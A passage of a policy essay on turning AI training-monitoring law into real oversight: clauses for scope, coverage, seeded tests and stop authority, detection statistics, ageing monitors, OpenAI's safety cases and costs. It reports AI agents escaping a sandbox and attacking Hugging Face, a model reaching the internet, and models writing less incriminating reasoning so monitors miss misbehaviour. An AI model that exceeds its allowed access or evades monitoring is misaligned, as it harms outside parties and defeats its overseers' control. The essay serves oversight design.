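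At some companies, such an officer will be one more symbolic structure. The difference is that the officer's authority is tested whenever safety conflicts with a launch. A rule could allow only the board's safety committee to restart a run the officer has stopped, and require it to give written reasons that an auditor may read. A determined company could still go ahead, but a director would have to sign for it. The rule would help least at a company that had appointed someone who would never object, so an auditor should check how the officer has used the power as well as the job description.

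## One training-oversight requirement tested against the conditions

Suppose a legislature imposes this duty: "The developer shall monitor reinforcement-learning runs for behaviour outside the authorised scope." The requirement is invented, but it is realistic because it addresses a known danger, leaves the method to the developer and is no vaguer than much of SB 53.

### Two ways to comply

One company complies within a month. A compliance officer writes a four-page monitoring policy, and engineers build a dashboard that counts alerts by day and severity. The alerts go to a shared mailbox that nobody has to open, and the policy has no criteria for stopping a run. Nobody wrote down the model's authorised scope beforehand, so when the model does something odd, the training team can decide afterwards that it was allowed. An auditor would find the policy, the dashboard and a year of logs, and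 could truthfully report that the company monitors its runs.

At a second company, a model is supposed to be fixing one program, but at 3 a.m. it tries to contact an outside server. The attempt fails. The server isn't on the list that the head of training signed before the run, so the monitor pages an engineer. She can't explain the attempt within half an hour, so she pauses the run. By noon a colleague has found the flaw in the task that rewarded this behaviour. The head of safety approves the restart, and the launch is delayed by two days.

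OpenAI moved towards the second arrangement after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check the model's internal activity and pass doubtful cases to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

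The same post shows a gap in the invented duty. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it thought were the riskiest, and did not monitor every job in which a model used tools. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a company could have fully complied with the invented duty and still missed the attack.

### Rewriting the duty

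The version below fixes the wording first and then adds a clause for each of the five conditions.

| Purpose | Rewritten clause | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Define the scope | Before a run or test, the head of training lists the systems, files and accounts the model may use. Any attempt to use others is out of scope, even if it fails | A signed and dated list |
| Cover all the risky work | The developer monitors every training run and evaluation in which a frontier model can use tools | The computing cluster's own record of jobs, to compare with the monitor's |
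| Measured results | Every quarter, an outside evaluator plants 200 violations without warning and counts how many the company catches | Detection rates for each kind of violation, and the number of false alarms |
| An able regulator | The evaluator sends the full results to the regulator's technical staff, who can question engineers and order more tests | The regulator's questions and the answers |
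| Adversarial review | A second team, which the regulator chooses and an industry fund pays, argues in writing that the monitoring doesn't work. The developer answers each point | The counter-case and the replies |
| Consequences | If the company catches fewer than 170, it suspends the affected kind of run until the evaluator confirms a repair. Hiding a result brings a fine based on turnover | Dates of the failure, suspension and retest |
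| Authority | The engineer on call stops the run unless she can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If nobody answers, the run stops automatically. Only the head of safety, or the board's safety committee on appeal, can restart it | Time-stamped alerts, stops and restarts, with reasons |

Failed attempts have to count because otherwise a strong barrier would hide the fact that a model was trying to get past it more often. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi likewise wants developers to treat an attempt as an incident even if something blocked it or the model gave up.

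The coverage clause needs a record that the training team doesn't keep itself. OpenAI's Control Room could provide one. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes it as a central service that gives each research job an identifier and checks the job before the model may produce output. An auditor could compare those identifiers with the monitor's records and ask about any job that appears in only one of the two. Some jobs might bypass the service, and OpenAI continuously looks for these, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

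The evidence also has to survive the incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. This protects an investigation from careless staff, dishonest staff and the agents themselves.

### What 180 out of 200 means

Suppose the company catches 180 of the 200 planted violations, where a violation should count as caught only if the run stopped in time, because an unread alert doesn't protect anyone. The detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. A pass mark of 170 works well for a single quarterly test. A company whose true rate is 90% would fail about 1% of the time, and one whose true rate is only 80% would pass about 4% of the time.

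These figures depend on having 200 separate trials. If the evaluator made 20 near-copies of each of ten incidents, and the monitor catches either all the copies of an incident or none, there were effectively only ten trials. Catching nine of the ten incidents gives an interval of about 60% to 98%.

The average can also hide poor detection of subtle violations. Suppose 150 of the planted violations were obvious and the company caught 147 of them (98%), but it caught only 33 of the 50 subtle ones (66%, with an interval of 52% to 78%). If most real violations are subtle, 66% is the better estimate of how many the company would catch. The evaluator could have produced an overall score anywhere from about 66% to 98% by changing the mix of obvious and subtle violations.

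A high detection rate also doesn't show that a monitor is useful unless the number of false alarms is known, because a monitor that flags everything would catch all 200. If a monitor wrongly flags one transcript in 1,000 and the company produces a million transcripts a day, staff will get 1,000 false alerts a day and soon stop reading them.

The result applies to unplanted violations only if they resemble the planted ones. Suppose the company also caught 45 real violations that quarter. If the 90% rate holds for real violations, there were about 50 and five got through. But if half of all real violations are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the monitor misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, its true detection rate is 45%. In that case there were about 100 violations and 55 got through, though the seeded test would still give the same 90% score.

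OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests did not capture. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. This was a sensible response, but the new tests cover only failures that someone has already seen.

A second search gives better evidence about real violations. Reviewers who haven't seen the monitor's alerts could read a random sample of transcripts and list the violations they find. If they find 40 and the monitor had flagged 30 of them, its detection rate is about 75%, with an interval of 60% to 86%. If violations are as rare as one in 2,000 transcripts, the reviewers would have to read about 80,000 to find 40. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers and the monitor tend to miss the same kinds of violations.

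OpenAI has published a different kind of test, in which it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack with its new safeguards in place, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had strengthened those safeguards in response to the same attack, so it would have been alarming if they had missed it.

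The September breach, in which a model in training reached the live internet, is more convincing because nobody had staged it. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But one success doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many breaches raised no alert. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. The company also warns readers not to infer from its incident reports how often its models misbehave.

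### When the method ages

A monitor that scores 90% in March may do much worse by September, even if nobody has changed it, because the models it checks have changed. If the law prescribes the method, the company can keep following it and producing the same documents even after the monitor has become less effective.

Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating is a good example. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described the method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. A legislature prescribing a monitoring method that year could reasonably have chosen this one.

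OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day that its written reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's technical documentation calls the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests, monitors failed to detect misbehaviour.

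The method still has some use. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its written reasoning.

If the law had required companies to read the reasoning, a compliant company would have had the same policy and monitor, and equally complete logs, for both models. It might have had fewer alerts to report for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, so the drop probably reflects some real improvement. But if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop may have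 occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

The seeded test can become outdated in the same way. If the evaluator keeps planting transcripts from an older model, the monitor will keep finding the telltale remarks in them and scoring 90%. The planted cases have to come from the model now in training, or a very similar one.

Lawmakers could deal with ageing in several ways:

| Remedy | What it would have done about Astra | Weakness |
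|---|---|---|
| Stated validity conditions | Approval of the monitor lapses when tests show that written reasoning has fallen below a set level of usefulness | Somebody has to choose the right condition and keep measuring it |
| Review when training methods change | A review begins before the company trains a model with a new design | The company can dispute that the design is new, and the decline may have another cause |
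| Expiry date | Approval lapses after six months, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem | It may come too late, and renewal can become routine |
| SB 53 | The developer reviews its framework at least once a year, and earlier if its own criteria call for it | The developer writes the criteria, and no official has to approve the result |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer reassesses its framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate | The developer makes the first judgement, and the duty depends on having a model on the EU market |

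The first remedy resembles Brundage and colleagues' proposal that every audit finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. For monitoring, OpenAI would have to state in its framework how informative the written reasoning must be. This seems feasible, since the company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour) both during training and before release.

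The threshold is harder to set. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI wants monitorability to be the first shared safety check but leaves the threshold open. Until one is set, a developer can measure a decline in monitorability, publish it and release the model anyway. OpenAI did this with Astra, although it also added monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves tools.

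Reviews triggered by a new design would start earlier. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which the network repeats some calculations before it produces the next piece of text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed mainly because other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily blame the technique for the decline in Astra. A review of only the new design might therefore have missed the cause, which is a reason to measure the decline directly as well.

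SB 53 relies mostly on the developer to notice when a method is outdated. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions, such as which models count as frontier models, but it doesn't have to recommend updates to the methods for monitoring them. A yearly review is also slow for this industry. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

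The European schedule is somewhat faster. OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do.

The best arrangement is probably to use validity conditions as the main safeguard and a six-month expiry date as a backstop. An expiry date is crude, but it requires the developer to show that the method still works, and it applies even if everyone has overlooked a problem. A public body would have to keep the conditions current, and Britain's AI Security Institute could contribute. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warned that progress in AI had outpaced several oversight practices and offered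 to help develop new ones, though it does not want to make them compulsory.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those in other dangerous industries, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

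The proposal is strong on technical detail. Under it, developers would monitor runs live, track whether models recognize when they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. They would also hide written reasoning from the automated graders that score a model during training. This addresses Baker and colleagues' finding that penalizing suspicious reasoning taught a model to stop writing it down. But the developer chooses the thresholds and takes the measurements, so an outsider would have to trust both.

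The proposal gives people inside the company real authority. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a research lead or vice-president, would review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the run. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. This seems right, because senior managers share the same deadlines.

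OpenAI's recent history gives some reason for concern. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to meet the release date. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such reports seriously. The new vetoes would be more reassuring if OpenAI published how often people used them.

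The consequences are mostly internal too. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, which is a good rule. Managers' performance reviews would also cover the safety case and how they responded to incidents. These reviews may help, but rating managers on diversity achieved little in the workplaces that Kalev and colleagues studied.

The guidelines give adversarial review a smaller role. They call for audits and for "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. Staff who work on the run may hold back in a pre-mortem, and role-played dissent seems less useful than real dissent. thezvi also worries about the guidelines' list of risks. Even a long list, like the one the Nimrod's engineers had, can contain only the dangers somebody has thought of.

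No regulator has to see or approve the safety cases. California could enforce them if OpenAI put them in its legally required framework. But the risk procedures in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI announced in May, cover models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. A promise about training that appears only in a blog post is much easier to drop than one in the framework.

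OpenAI has started to put the idea into practice. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. Raj reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. The Control Room service can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and it blocks all requests if it fails.

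This makes the safety case hard to skip, but it could also encourage cosmetic ones, because the software can check only that an approved case exists, not whether it is good. A researcher who needs approval before starting work will want a template, and a manager with 50 cases to approve will welcome templated ones. An auditor should read a random sample of approved cases and ask what the team changed because of each one. Approval has become a formality if most of the cases differ only in title and date.

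### What the substantive version costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls this a "hidden operational tax". Staff, outside tests and pauses cost extra. Except for the 20%, the figures below are invented. They describe a developer that spends $100 million a year generating output in training and testing.

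| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring | 20% of $100 million | $20 million |
| Staff on call | Three posts filled day and night, with five people each at $400,000 | $6 million |
| Outside evaluator and counter-case | Four rounds at $500,000 | $2 million |
| Pauses for false alarms | Two half-hour stops a week, at $400,000 an hour | About $21 million |

The total is about $49 million, or a quarter of one per cent of turnover for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That is still far more than the $1 million California can charge for a violation, so fear of one such penalty would not make this company comply. The table leaves out the one-off work of rebuilding computer systems. OpenAI said that work involved great cost and delay, and many of its research jobs were still on hold in August.

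A company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would probably have smaller training runs, so it would spend less on monitoring and pauses. Its spending on staff and outside tests, put at $8 million, would fall much less. That $8 million would be 1.6% of the company's revenue, which is unwelcome but affordable. It would be 40% of revenue for a start-up with $20 million a year, and a university group could not pay it.

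Most start-ups and universities don't need the full version, because their models are much less capable. In August, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training and tests that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The law could draw a similar line. A small developer above that line could avoid having 15 people on call by letting the run stop automatically when an alert comes at night and looking into it in the morning. This would save most of the staff costs but lose some computing time. Several small developers could also share one monitoring service, as long as an outside evaluator tested it on each developer's own models.

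The hardest case is a small company that trains a very capable model cheaply, perhaps by starting from one that anyone can download. It may not be able to afford even the reduced version. An exemption based on revenue would let it train without monitoring, although its agents could do as much damage as a larger company's. If the duty instead depends on what the model can do, the company will have to find a partner, get public help or give up the training run.
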